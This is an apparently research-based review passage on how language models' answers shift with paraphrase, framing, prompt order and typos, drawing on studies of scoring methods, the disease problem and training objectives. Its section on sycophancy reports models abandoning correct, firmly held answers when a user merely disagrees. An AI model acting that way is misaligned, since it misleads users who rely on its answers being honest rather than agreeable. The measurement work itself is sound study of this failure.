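de Zarzà and colleagues published a study of what they call reasoning agents in March 2026, although each test was a single prompt that asked a model to solve a problem step by step. They used 19 problems from fields such as physics, chemistry and economics. Besides repeating each problem unchanged, they paraphrased it, reordered its facts, lengthened it, shortened it, set it in an academic or a business context, and added a contrast with a different scenario. Seven open models solved every version once at temperature 0.7.

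De Zarzà and colleagues scored each solution by its similarity to a reference solution, as measured by a small language model. A response counted as stable if rewording the problem changed this score by less than 0.05. The share of stable responses ranged from 27.0% for gpt-oss-20b to 79.6% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The contrast was the most disruptive change and lowered every model's average score, but the researchers acknowledge that it does not strictly preserve meaning.

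The study's figures only partly support its conclusion that larger models are less robust. The smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B was more stable than Qwen3-235B-A22B, at 79.6% against 69.7%. In the gpt-oss family, however, the larger model was much more stable, at 64.5% against 27.0%, and also did better on the study's two other measures of robustness. In the Hermes family, the larger model had more stable responses, but its scores changed more on average.

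The samples are too small to be conclusive. Each model was tested on 19 problems in eight versions, or 152 cases, so the gap between the two Qwen models amounts to 15 cases. The scores also measure only overall similarity, which may have little to do with whether the answers were right. The 1,024-token limit on responses may also have cut off answers from models that reason at length.

### The dispute over rigid scoring

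Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity arises because scoring programs recognize only one form of a right answer. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, which GPT-4o produced by paraphrasing the original prompts. The templates varied the instructions, the option labels and the way the prompt asked for a response. For multiple-choice questions, the traditional scoring method compared the probabilities the model gave to the listed options. In the alternative method, the model answered freely and another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged whether the answer matched the correct one.

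The difference was largest for the nine-billion-parameter Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge. Under traditional scoring, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The low end is what guessing achieves with four options, which suggests that the method had stopped measuring the model's ability. With a language model as judge, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. The rankings of four open models also became more consistent across templates, with their average correlation rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

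This stability does not seem to come from the judge itself. Hua and colleagues repeated the ARC-Challenge test with GPT-4o-mini as judge and got nearly the same results. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the traditional method, which already used software that recognizes equivalent expressions, produced rankings as stable as the judge's. Any method that accepts all correct forms of an answer should therefore produce similarly stable rankings.

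This is strong evidence that rigid scoring can produce large swings in accuracy, and it casts doubt on earlier results that used such scoring. The evidence is less clear for individual questions. Hua and colleagues also had people grade the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The table shows how often a question's 12 answers were all graded right or all graded wrong.

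| Benchmark | Model | Same verdict under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 88% |
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma-2 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | Gemma-2 | 80% |
| MATH | GPT-4.1-mini | 68% |
| NarrativeQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 66% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemma-2 | 52% |
| All six | | 73% |

Hua and colleagues present these figures as evidence that templates have minimal impact, but the figures equally support the opposite conclusion, since the template determined whether the model was right on 27% of the questions. Random sampling cannot explain these changes, because the models used greedy decoding. The figure for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, is especially low, perhaps because Gemma-2 was often guessing. The high figure for SimpleQA is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because a model that is wrong every time also gets the same verdict every time.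 GPT-4.1-mini answered only 16% of the questions on that benchmark correctly when Faghih and colleagues tested it.

The small standard deviation on ARC-Challenge is compatible with mixed verdicts on 14% of questions. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, of which 140 depend on the template, and each of these 140 has an even chance of being answered correctly under any given template. The number of correct answers would then have a standard deviation of √(140 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 6. That is 0.6 percentage points of accuracy, close to the 0.5 points that Hua and colleagues measured.

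The criticism applies to some studies more than others. *Brittlebench* relies on a program that reads a letter from a marked field, so some of the losses from padding may come from misformatted answers. Faghih and colleagues scored factual answers by meaning, using four language models as judges and accepting a label only if at least three agreed, including both OpenAI judges. GPT-4.1's result still changed on 9% to 14% of factual questions. Hua and colleagues also kept the questions the same, so their results don't measure how stable models are when questions are reworded.

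### Stable choices and similar responses

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) found no detectable effect of rewording in *When Protection Overrides Consequences*. They asked nine models what to rescue first when a person or animal is in little danger and an object is about to be damaged. In one prompt, steady rain starts to fall on a dog in a waterproof coat and on an unframed watercolour. Most models usually chose the object, but all nine sometimes chose the person or animal.

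To check whether the choices depended on phrasing, Li and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrite all 285 prompts. Two other models checked whether each rewrite kept the original's meaning and constraints and read as natural English, and rejected rewrites that barely changed the wording. That left 262 prompts, which four models answered four times each. The table shows how often they chose the person or animal.

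| Model | Original | Paraphrase | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.7% | 11.7% | −3.0 (−6.3 to +0.3) |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 17.4% | 19.5% | +2.1 (−4.8 to +9.1) |
| Kimi K3 | 16.7% | 15.7% | −1.1 (−5.6 to +3.8) |
| Jev 1.13 | 78.6% | 73.0% | −5.6 (−22.3 to +9.8) |

Every interval includes zero, so there is no reliable sign of a shift. The intervals for the first three models rule out a large change in the overall rate, but the interval for Jev allows a fall of 22 points. Changes in opposite directions could also cancel out and not show up in the rates. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3 each switched sides at least once in four runs on 35% of the prompts even when the wording stayed the same, so a switch after rewording would, by itself, be weak evidence that the rewording caused it.

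In another experiment by Li and colleagues, rewording did seem to matter a little. They took conversations in which a model had already judged that the object was at greater risk, edited that judgement, and let the model choose. The model dots3-note-prev chose the object 97.1% of the time with its original wording, 91.4% with a paraphrase, and 81.5% with the risk comparison removed. Paraphrasing the judgement therefore lowered the rate by more than a third as much as removing the comparison did. For the other model, Qwen3.5-27B, the paraphrase made little difference (39.8% against 38.8%).

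Models can also show a different kind of stability, giving similar responses each time they receive the same request, even when it has no single right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and drew 50 responses from each model to each request. In 79% of cases, a model's responses to one request had an average similarity above 0.8, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for responses to unrelated requests. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly compared it to a river, and a smaller group of responses was about a weaver.

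Paraphrases of the same request also produced responses that shared whole phrases. This similarity is not evidence of reliability, and a user who rewords a creative request may well want something new.

### Comparing models with people

People misread questions too, so a model's flip rate is easier to interpret alongside a human baseline. Li and colleagues nearly provide one. They made their 285 prompts from 34 scenes by changing details that should not affect the choice, such as the breed of a dog or the age of a person. Four people judged every prompt, and all 1,140 of their answers favoured the object. Claude Sonnet 5, the most consistent of the nine models in choosing the object, chose the person or animal at least once on 14% of the prompts.

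This comparison somewhat favors people. Five reviewers had screened the scenes before the test, partly by considering whether they would save the object first, so the choices were likely to seem clear to other people. The four raters also saw only the original wordings, so their perfect record shows consistency across small changes of detail, not across paraphrases.

The annotators in the study by Faghih and colleagues judged whether paraphrased questions asked the same thing, but did not answer them. They agreed with the filter between 92% and 98% of the time, which suggests that people would recognize most of the pairs as equivalent. However, this is easier when the two questions appear side by side than when they appear separately, and even someone who sees them together may answer them differently.

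A better baseline would ask people the original and reworded questions far enough apart in time that they could not repeat a remembered answer. It would also need to match people and models for accuracy, because someone who doesn't know a fact may guess differently on two occasions for reasons unrelated to the wording, just as a model does when its answer is close to a guess.

### Elementary questions for current models

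*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), published by Google researchers in November 2026, tested 18 models, including newer ones than the larger paraphrase studies covered. It used 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them, arranged in families of four. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to answer consistently across a family. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best on this measure, at 92.4%, and some of the smaller models did far worse. Across the 18 models, the gap between getting at least one answer in a family right and getting them all right ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points.

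These figures don't measure how often rewording alone changes a model's answer. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) describes each family as one question and three variations, which change the wording, the objects or the layout. A model may therefore fail on a variation because the objects are different. For the best models, the lower score is also about what ordinary errors would produce. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all four answers right in 0.97⁴, or 89%, of families. Across all the models, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, so most of the failures Kelly and colleagues recorded concern how models read images, not how they respond to reworded text.

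## Reframed questions and stated opinions

Decision theorists required invariance of people long before anyone required it of language models. Under their principle of description invariance, a person's preference between two options should not depend on how the options are described. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, Tversky and Kahneman (1986) ranked the assumptions behind the standard theory of rational choice by how hard they are to give up. Some theorists had questioned transitivity, the rule that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C, but invariance was one of two assumptions that Tversky and Kahneman considered essential. Most theories assume it without stating it, because they represent a gamble as a list of outcomes and probabilities and treat two descriptions that produce the same list as the same gamble.

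If a person would recognize on reflection that two descriptions present the same problem, the principle requires them to make the same choice under both, even if they have not stopped to reflect.

### The disease problem

Tversky and Kahneman (1981) reported the best-known violation in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They asked students to choose between two programs to fight an imaginary disease that would probably kill 600 people. One group read that 200 people would be saved under program A, while program B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The other group read that 400 people would die under program C, while under program D there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would.

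| Wording | Chose the certain option | Chose the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 people) | 72% (A) | 28% (B) |
| Lives lost (155 people) | 22% (C) | 78% (D) |

Tversky and Kahneman explain the reversal with prospect theory, in which people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further life saved or lost matters less than the one before. Suppose, for illustration, that saving n lives has the value √n and losing n lives has the value −√n. Saving 200 for certain is then worth 14.1, and a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth 24.5/3, or 8.2, so A beats B. Losing 400 for certain is worth −20, and a two-thirds chance of losing 600 is worth −16.3, so D beats C. The wording changes the preference because "saved" suggests a reference point at which everyone dies, and "die" suggests one at which everyone lives.

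This explains the choices without justifying them. The case against them is an argument with two premises:

1. The two wordings name the same outcomes with the same probabilities.
2. A rational choice depends only on the outcomes and their probabilities.
3. Therefore the change of wording should not change a rational choice.

Violations can also cost people money. In another problem, 150 students made two choices at once. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000. The second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. 73% of the students chose the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% chose the opposite pair, which is $10 better either way, with a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750. When Tversky and Kahneman showed 86 other people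 the combined figures, all of them chose the better pair.

### Whether "200" means exactly 200

The first premise assumes that "200 people will be saved" means exactly 200, so that the other 400 die. In *Communicating numeric quantities in context*, Mandel (2015) asked people how they had read the number in a similar problem. 64% read it as "at least", 30% as "exactly", and 6% as "at most". Saving at least 200 people is better than letting at least 400 die, so someone who reads the numbers this way can sensibly prefer A to B and D to C. The wording had no effect on choices among people who read the numbers as exact, or when Mandel completed the descriptions, as in "200 people will be saved and 400 people will not be saved".

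Larger experiments have still found the effect when the wording is precise. In *Exactly*, Simmons and Nelson (2013) repeated one of Mandel's earlier experiments with about two and a half times as many people, and still found a strong effect when the options included the word "exactly". They also report classroom results from a colleague who used the same word with 250 students. Of those who read about lives saved, 63% chose the certain option, compared with 25% of those who read about deaths.

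*Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* (DeKay, 2026) provides the best estimate of how much incomplete descriptions contribute to the framing effect. The study tested 1,697 American adults on four problems. With the usual wording, participants chose the gamble 23.8% of the time when the problem described gains and 47.5% when it described losses. When the descriptions of both options included what would be saved and what would be lost, the figures were 25.0% and 34.9%, so completing the descriptions shrank the effect from 24 points to 10. Earlier studies that found no effect with complete descriptions usually had fewer than 100 people in that comparison, too few to detect a 10-point effect reliably.

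Mandel's objection therefore explains much, but not all, of the effect. It also applies to language model benchmarks that pair "200 will be saved" with "400 will die", because many readers do not take the two statements to be equivalent.

### What a speaker's wording gives away

The second premise leaves out the person who describes the options. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames*, distinguish logical equivalence from information equivalence. Two descriptions are logically equivalent if each implies the other. Logically equivalent descriptions are also information-equivalent if a listener can learn nothing relevant from the speaker's choice between them.

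A speaker's choice of frame is often informative. In *Framing Effects and Rationality*, Sher and McKenzie describe an experiment in which people rolled a die six times and reported the result. Some had a die with one black side and five white ones, and others had the reverse. When black came up three times out of six, 83% of the people with one black side reported the number of black results, compared with 36% of those with five. People tend to mention whatever is more common than they expected. Listeners use this information too. In another experiment, people poured half the water from a full cup into an empty one and were then asked for one of the cups. They handed over the cup that had started full more often when asked for the "half-empty" cup than when asked for the "half-full" one.

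By Bayes' rule, if a speaker is more likely to use wording "A" when condition C holds, then hearing "A" makes C more probable than hearing "B" does. Suppose half of all treatments are unusually dangerous, and doctors quote the death rate for 80% of the dangerous ones and 40% of the others, and the survival rate for the rest. A patient who hears a death rate should put the chance that the treatment is unusually dangerous at 0.4/(0.4 + 0.2), or 67%. A patient who hears a survival rate should put it at 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3), or 25%. If the patient does not know what rate is normal, "20% die" and "80% survive" can therefore justify different decisions.

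It is less clear how far this justifies the choices in the disease problem. Sher and McKenzie gave people full descriptions of the two programs, asked which they preferred, and then had them describe the programs to a committee. Of those who preferred the certain program, 81% described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. "200 people will be saved" is therefore mild evidence that the speaker recommends the program. But the problem already gives the outcomes and their probabilities, so a recommendation is useful only if the speaker knows something else. Sher and McKenzie say it is not known whether such hints matter in choices of this kind.

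Fisher, a philosopher at University College London, raises the different problem that people may not recognize two descriptions as equivalent. Fisher concludes that many apparent framing effects may not violate description invariance, properly stated, and that the people who show them may not be irrational. This defense is reasonable for someone who could not have worked out the equivalence. It is weaker when subtraction is enough to show the equivalence, as in the disease problem, and weaker still for a model that can do the subtraction when asked.

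Many studies of framing do not use equivalent descriptions. In *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, Kühberger (2023) distinguishes equivalent descriptions from emphasis framing, such as presenting aid to the poor as a humanitarian act or as government spending. Emphasis frames draw attention to different considerations, so a model can respond differently to them without violating description invariance. Kühberger cites a count of 380 framing papers from 1997 to 2007, in which about 60% used emphasis framing and only about 20% used equivalent descriptions.

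### Framing experiments on language models

Models that answer directly can show framing effects at least as large as people's. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) used four scenarios in which 600 people, thousands of dollars, pieces of equipment or hectares of forest were at risk. Each offered a choice between saving a third of the total for certain and taking a gamble that would save all or none of it. The researchers worded every scenario as both a gain and a loss and ran each version 30 times. In some runs, the model could open up to four cards with more facts about the options, such as their cost or worst case, before choosing.

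| Model | Safe choices, gain wording | Safe choices, loss wording | Gap in points | Gap with up to four cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% | 60 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 | 7 |

The first three columns of figures are for runs without cards. The last column suggests that more information makes most of the models less sensitive to the wording, but the cards mostly listed drawbacks of the gamble. They could have shrunk the gap by pushing a model towards the safe option under both wordings, even if it stayed just as sensitive to the wording.

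The size of the effect also depended on details unrelated to gains and losses. Without cards, rewording a scenario while keeping its frame changed the gap by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model. With cards, most of the remaining gap for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o came from one scenario, an outbreak in which "400 people will die for certain". This scenario closely resembles the original disease problem, which was probably in both models' training data, but Chandramouli and Gernand did not test whether that explained the gap.

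They also gave the original scenarios to 198 students. When students had opened at most one card, they chose the safe option in 69% of decisions under gain wording and 49% under loss wording. But each topic appeared in only one wording, and the gain scenarios always came first, so topic and order may account for some of the difference. Chandramouli and Gernand do not compare the size of this difference with the models' gaps.

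*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) offers a more closely matched comparison, testing 20 models and people on the same kind of risky choice. The models fell into two groups. Conversational models responded to whether the choice was worded as a gain or a loss and to the order of the options, and behaved slightly more like people. Reasoning models were insensitive to both and came closer to maximizing the expected payoff. Comparisons between related open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning accounted for much of the difference. This is plausible because a model that calculates the expected payoff gets the same number from either wording.

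Advice rarely depends on a single calculation, and reframing a question can change the advice that reasoning models give too. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 scenarios about decisions in health, finance, careers and law, such as whether to have a treatment. Each stated either the chance of a good outcome or the chance of not getting it, for instance "80% chance of success" or "20% chance of not succeeding". Seven models had to answer yes, no or uncertain. Changing the wording changed the answer in 32.4% of cases, ranging from 22% for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63% for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which can reason before answering, changed their answers in about a third of cases.

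Only 0.63% of cases switched between yes and no, and 98% of the changes were to or from "uncertain". Most often, a model was uncertain under gain wording and answered no under loss wording. A user could well get a warning from the loss wording, therefore, but no clear recommendation from the gain wording.

Zhang and colleagues largely removed the effect by putting the probabilities into a standard form, which reduced the share of changed answers from 34.2% to 6.7% in a follow-up with three models. Tversky and Kahneman had observed in 1986 that invariance would hold if people converted every version of a problem into one standard form before evaluating it. People do this automatically with much of what they see and hear, but not with choices.

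All of the 32.4% can fairly be counted as error on this benchmark, because templates supplied the wording and it carried no information. But a real user who asks about a "20% chance of not succeeding" has chosen those words, perhaps because failure would be hard for them to bear, and more cautious advice may then be appropriate. The model receives the same text in both cases, so a benchmark that assigns frames by template can penalize a response that would be sensible in conversation.

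Rewording the question can have a larger effect than rewording the probabilities. Cheung and colleagues reported in 2025 that most of the language models they tested leaned towards answering "no" in moral dilemmas, so their advice reversed with the wording of the question. People did not show this bias. Equivariance requires the answer to change when the question is reversed. "Should I report my colleague?" and "Should I keep quiet about my colleague?" call for opposite answers, and a model that answers "no" to both has advised both silence and reporting. Information leakage is a poor defence of this behaviour, because no hint in the wording about the user's situation could make both pieces of advice right.

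### When a user's opinion is evidence

A model is sycophantic if it adjusts its answers to agree with the user. OpenAI withdrew one version of GPT-4o after users complained that it was sycophantic. Pres and colleagues treat sycophancy as a failure of invariance. They hold that prompts that differ only in the preference the user reveals should get equivalent answers. A model violates this requirement if it answers B to a question but answers C when the user adds "I think the answer is C".

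The difficulty is the same as with frames. A preference is no evidence about a fact, but an opinion may be, because people who know something about a subject are more likely to name the right answer. In causal terms, the right answer is one of the causes of an informed person's opinion. Let x be the question, s the user's statement and y a possible answer. Bayes' rule gives

P(y | x, s) ∝ P(y | x) · P(s | y, x).

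The probability of each answer after the user's statement is proportional to its probability before the statement times how likely the user would be to make that statement if the answer were right.

Suppose a model answering a four-option question gives B a probability of 0.6, C 0.2, and A and D 0.1 each, and the user says C. Suppose also that users name the right option 40% of the time and each wrong option 20% of the time. Multiplying each option's probability by the chance that a user would say C if that option were right gives 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 for B, 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 for C, and 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 each for A and D. Dividing by the total, 0.24, lowers B to 0.5 and raises C to 0.33, so B is still the best answer.

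Now suppose that users are right 70% of the time and name each wrong option 10% of the time. The products are 0.06 for B, 0.14 for C and 0.01 for each of the others, which sum to 0.22. The probability of C rises to 0.14/0.22, or about 0.64, so the answer should change to C.

| Option | Before the user speaks | Users right 40% of the time | Users right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
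| B | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

In the second case, a model that kept to B would satisfy the invariance requirement but be wrong far more often than one that switched. In this example, the model should switch to C when the user's accuracy is above 50%. B starts three times as probable as C, so the user must be more than three times as likely to say C when C is right as when B is right. The probabilities should stay exactly the same only if the user is guessing, which gives an accuracy of 25%.

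A user's stated opinion can be evidence against the option it names. On questions about popular myths, people may choose a particular option more often when it is wrong than when it is right. If users say C 50% of the time when B is right and 40% of the time when C is right, a user's answer of C should raise a model's confidence in B relative to C.

Invariance can also be useful even when users are well informed, because someone who asks for a second opinion may intend to combine it with their own. In the 40% case, B starts ahead of C by 3 to 1, and the user's opinion should reduce that to 3 to 2. If the model makes this adjustment and the user then makes it again, the odds become 3 to 4 and the user settles on C, although the evidence favors B. A model that ignored the user's opinion would avoid this double counting. Whether it should do so depends on how the user will use the answer, which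 a test built from pairs of prompts does not specify.

### How hard a claim pushes and how firmly an answer was held

Most studies of sycophancy report how often a model's answer changes after the user suggests another one. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, published in October 2026, warn that this rate mixes two quantities, the influence of the suggestion and the firmness of the original answer. They separate the two with log-probabilities. If a model prefers B and the user suggests C, then

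gap₀ = log p(B) − log p(C), without the suggestion,

gap(s) = log p(B | s) − log p(C | s), with it, and

push = gap₀ − gap(s).

The first gap, gap₀, measures firmness, and the push is how much the suggestion reduced B's lead. C can become the answer only if the push is at least as large as gap₀.

In the worked example, gap₀ is log 3, or 1.10. A user who is right 40% of the time is twice as likely to say C when C is right as when B is right, so the push should be log 2, or 0.69, which leaves B ahead. For a user who is right 70% of the time, the ratio is seven, so the push should be log 7, or 1.95, which puts C ahead. A second model that starts with 0.96 on B and 0.02 on C has a gap₀ of log 48, or 3.87, so a push of 1.95 doesn't change its answer. Counting changed answers would suggest that the second model resists users better, although the opinion pushed both models by the same amount.

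Yao and colleagues measured both quantities in 13 versions of open models, taken before, during and after the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. This training made the models' leads two to twenty times as large but usually changed their accuracy by only a few points. Within each model, the push from the sentence "I think the answer is X" was fairly steady, varying by at most a factor of two or three between loosely and firmly held answers. A model's overall rate of changed answers therefore mostly reflected the size of its leads. A low rate is not in itself a sign of good judgement, because a large lead protects a wrong answer from a good correction as much as it protects a right answer from a bad suggestion.

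A steady push is roughly consistent with Bayes' rule, since the strength of the evidence does not depend on how confident the listener was. The models also tended to give a professor's claim more weight than that of a stranger who is almost always wrong. But much of the push did not come from evidence. The sentence "One of the listed options is X" is true of every option, yet it pushed the models between half as much and just as much as a statement by a professor who specializes in the topic. Invariance is the right requirement for this part of the effect, and the models fail it.

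The failure was clearer in conversation. When "I think the answer is X" came before the question, the fully trained and partly trained assistants switched to the wrong option on 12% to 52% of the questions they had answered correctly. When the same statement came as a reply to their answer, they switched on 61% to 100%. Some increase is defensible, because a user who still disagrees after seeing an answer may have a better reason than one who guesses in advance. But evidence of the same strength should overturn loosely held answers more often than firm ones. Every OLMo-2 assistant gave up all of the firmest fifth of its answers. The final Llama-3.1 and Mistral assistants gave up nearly all of theirs, and the final Qwen2.5 assistant gave up about a quarter.

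These were mostly small models, with seven or eight billion parameters, and they chose a letter without reasoning first. Yao and colleagues checked some of the results from before the conversation stage on models of up to 72 billion parameters and found a similar push. They suggest that a model that handles disagreement well would keep a firm answer when the user objects without giving a reason, trust a credible source more than a discredited one, and yield more readily when it was initially unsure. Each of these behaviors appeared in some of the 13 versions, but no version showed all three.

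## Why trained language models depart from invariance

Developers usually pretrain a language model to predict the next token across a huge collection of text, then train it further to act as an assistant. The goal of pretraining conflicts with invariance to wording, because a text's wording is evidence about who wrote it and what comes next.

### Accurate prediction depends on wording

Both of these questions ask whether someone can safely combine a painkiller with alcohol:

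- can i drink on ibuprofen lol
- Is concurrent use of ibuprofen and alcohol contraindicated?

The casual wording is typical of internet forums, and the formal one of medical reference works. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of forum answers say it is fine, compared with 10% of answers in medical works. Suppose also that the casual wording comes from a forum 80% of the time, and the formal wording 10% of the time. If w is the kind of source, the probability of an answer y after a question x is

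p(y | x) = Σ_w p(w | x) p(y | w).

The answer "it's fine" then has a probability of 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.50 after the casual wording and 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.15 after the formal one. A perfect predictor of text would output these different probabilities even though the medical facts are the same. Predicting what people write after the question is therefore not an invariant task, although answering the question is.

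An invariant predictor would have to give the same probability after both wordings. If the wordings are equally common, the best single probability is 0.325, and the extra loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two correct distributions, about 0.10 bits per answer. Pretraining therefore penalizes a model for ignoring the wording.

*Apples to Apples?* (2026) argues that paraphrases carry different information, so there is no theoretical reason for a model to give two paraphrases more similar probabilities than it gives a sentence and its translation. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) concludes from earlier experiments that a prompt's presentation influences which task a model infers, as one would expect if models treat wording as evidence.

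If this explanation is right, wording should matter most where sources disagree. The effect should also shrink when the prompt names the source, such as a medical reference work, because the model then has less to infer from the wording. The explanation doesn't account well for answers that flip after an extra space, which reveals almost nothing about the writer. It applies most directly to pretrained models, because developers want an assistant to give everyone the same medical facts.

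### Losses that score each example alone

Later training could remove the dependence on wording, but the standard methods don't aim at it directly. Pres and colleagues write out the two main objectives. Supervised training maximizes

Σ log p(y | x)

over pairs of a prompt x and a target response y. Reinforcement learning maximizes

Σ E[reward(x, ŷ)],

where ŷ is a response that the model produces to x. Each sum has one term per prompt, and no term compares the responses to two prompts.

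Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 after one wording of a question and 0.6 after another. Its supervised score is log 0.9 + log 0.6 = log 0.54. A model that gives "Paris" a probability of about 0.735 after both wordings has the same score, so its consistency earns no advantage under the supervised objective.

A training objective that scores examples separately can still produce an invariant model. If the training data pair both wordings with "Paris", the best possible model gives "Paris" a probability of 1 for both. Pres and colleagues accept that consistency can emerge from such objectives when the data follow regular patterns and cover enough cases, and the model is flexible enough. They doubt that coverage will improve much, because developers have already used most of the text that is easy to obtain.

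### Uneven coverage of wordings

A model may do better with some wordings because its training data contained more text like them. *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation* (2022) proposed an early version of this idea, that prompts with lower perplexity work better on average. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a model. Only 9 of the study's 108 prompts occurred in the training data, so the study used perplexity as a stand-in for how common similar text was. However, *The language of prompting* (2023) reported many cases in which neither perplexity nor word frequency predicted performance as expected.

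*Adam's Law* (Lu, Z.L. and colleagues, 2026) estimates the frequency of a sentence as the geometric mean of the frequencies of its words. GPT-4o-mini rewrote school mathematics problems from GSM8K in common and in uncommon words, and three annotators kept only the 738 pairs that they all judged equivalent. The common wording raised accuracy from 63.6% to 71.5% for DeepSeek-V3, from 60.7% to 68.7% for GPT-4o-mini, and from 80.5% to 88.8% for Llama-3.3-70B.

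These gains are large for paraphrases that had passed human checks, but frequency may not be the cause. GPT-4o-mini was instructed to use "more common, simpler words" in one version and "less common, more complex words" in the other, so the versions differed in difficulty too. The scores are also oddly low, given that Qwen3-1.7B, a far smaller model than DeepSeek-V3, answered 83% of the original GSM8K questions correctly when Faghih and colleagues tested it. A fairer test would compare equally simple wordings that differ only in frequency. If the advantage disappeared, coverage would not be a good explanation for it.

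Changing the training data gives stronger evidence than comparing prompts. Janeiro and colleagues trained separate models on the same documents in English and in Spanish. At one billion parameters, the English model scored 5.3 points higher on ARC-Easy, a science benchmark, when the researchers compared the probabilities of the listed answers. When the models wrote their own answers, the scores were almost equal, at 33.1% and 33.2%. To separate the effect of wording from that of language, the researchers also trained an English model on text translated into Spanish and back. All three models were sensitive to the phrasing of the answers.

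They also replaced each correct answer with whichever of its paraphrases the model found most probable, leaving the wrong answers unchanged. Accuracy rose by about 8 points for the smallest English model and 14 for the larger ones. Some of that rise is automatic, because taking the best of several phrasings can only raise an option's score. The experiment also concerns the wording of answers, and nobody has yet shown as directly that uneven coverage makes models sensitive to the wording of questions. One could test this directly by training two models on the same facts, one with a single wording of each question and one with many, and then testing both on wordings that neither saw in training.

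### Reading order and the causal mask

Some departures come from the causal mask, which lets each token draw only on earlier ones. The internal state at position t, the list of numbers that represents the text up to that point, is therefore a function of the first t tokens alone:

hₜ = f(x₁, …, xₜ).

If a prompt gives a question and its answer options before the passage they refer to, the hidden states of the options cannot contain any information from the passage. At the final tokens, the model can draw on both, but it must match the passage to options that it processed without that context.

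In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) tested this explanation on four reading benchmarks, using 21 models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. Average accuracy was 69.3% when the passage came first and 54.5% when it came last, which was about the same as with no passage. They then changed which information was available to the options.

| Prompt order and change | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
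| Passage first | 69.3% |
| Passage first, options blocked from drawing on it | 42.5% |
| Passage last | 54.5% |
| Passage last, with option states copied from the passage-first run | 60.5% |
| Passage last, with the options repeated after it | 62.8% |

These are interventions, so they support a causal claim. Giving the options access to the passage recovered 6 to 8 of the 14.7 points. Blocking access lowered accuracy well below the passage-last level, which suggests the altered mask also disrupted the models in other ways.

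Ok and Lee considered two rival explanations. The first was that the models forgot the options while reading the passage, but the models could repeat the options 94.7% of the time when the passage came last and 93.5% when it came first. The second was that training data usually put the passage first. The accuracy gap between the two orders was about the same in pretrained models (14.7 points) and their instruction-tuned versions (14.1), and five worked examples of the unusual order raised accuracy on that order by only 3.1 points. These results do not rule out the second explanation, because both versions of each model had the same pretraining, and ordinary text may also favour one order.

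Comparisons between kinds of network are more persuasive. The gap was 2.3 points for Flan-T5 models, which read the prompt in both directions, and close to zero for Dream, a seven-billion-parameter model that can also draw on later tokens. It was 18.5 points for FalconMamba, which reads from left to right without attention. Ok and Lee also found no gap in older two-directional models such as BERT, but these seem to have been guessing, which would hide any gap. A large gap in a capable model that reads in both directions would count against the explanation.

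The causal mask explains why the order of a prompt's parts matters, but not why replacing "pneumothorax" with "collapsed lung" would change an answer, since both terms occupy the same place in the prompt.

### Misspelt words

Typos degrade most models' performance more than paraphrases do, possibly because of how text is split into tokens. A tokenizer usually keeps a common word such as "capital" whole, but it has no entry for "captial" and may split it into fragments such as "capt" and "ial". The model then has to recognize the word from a sequence of tokens that was rare in training.

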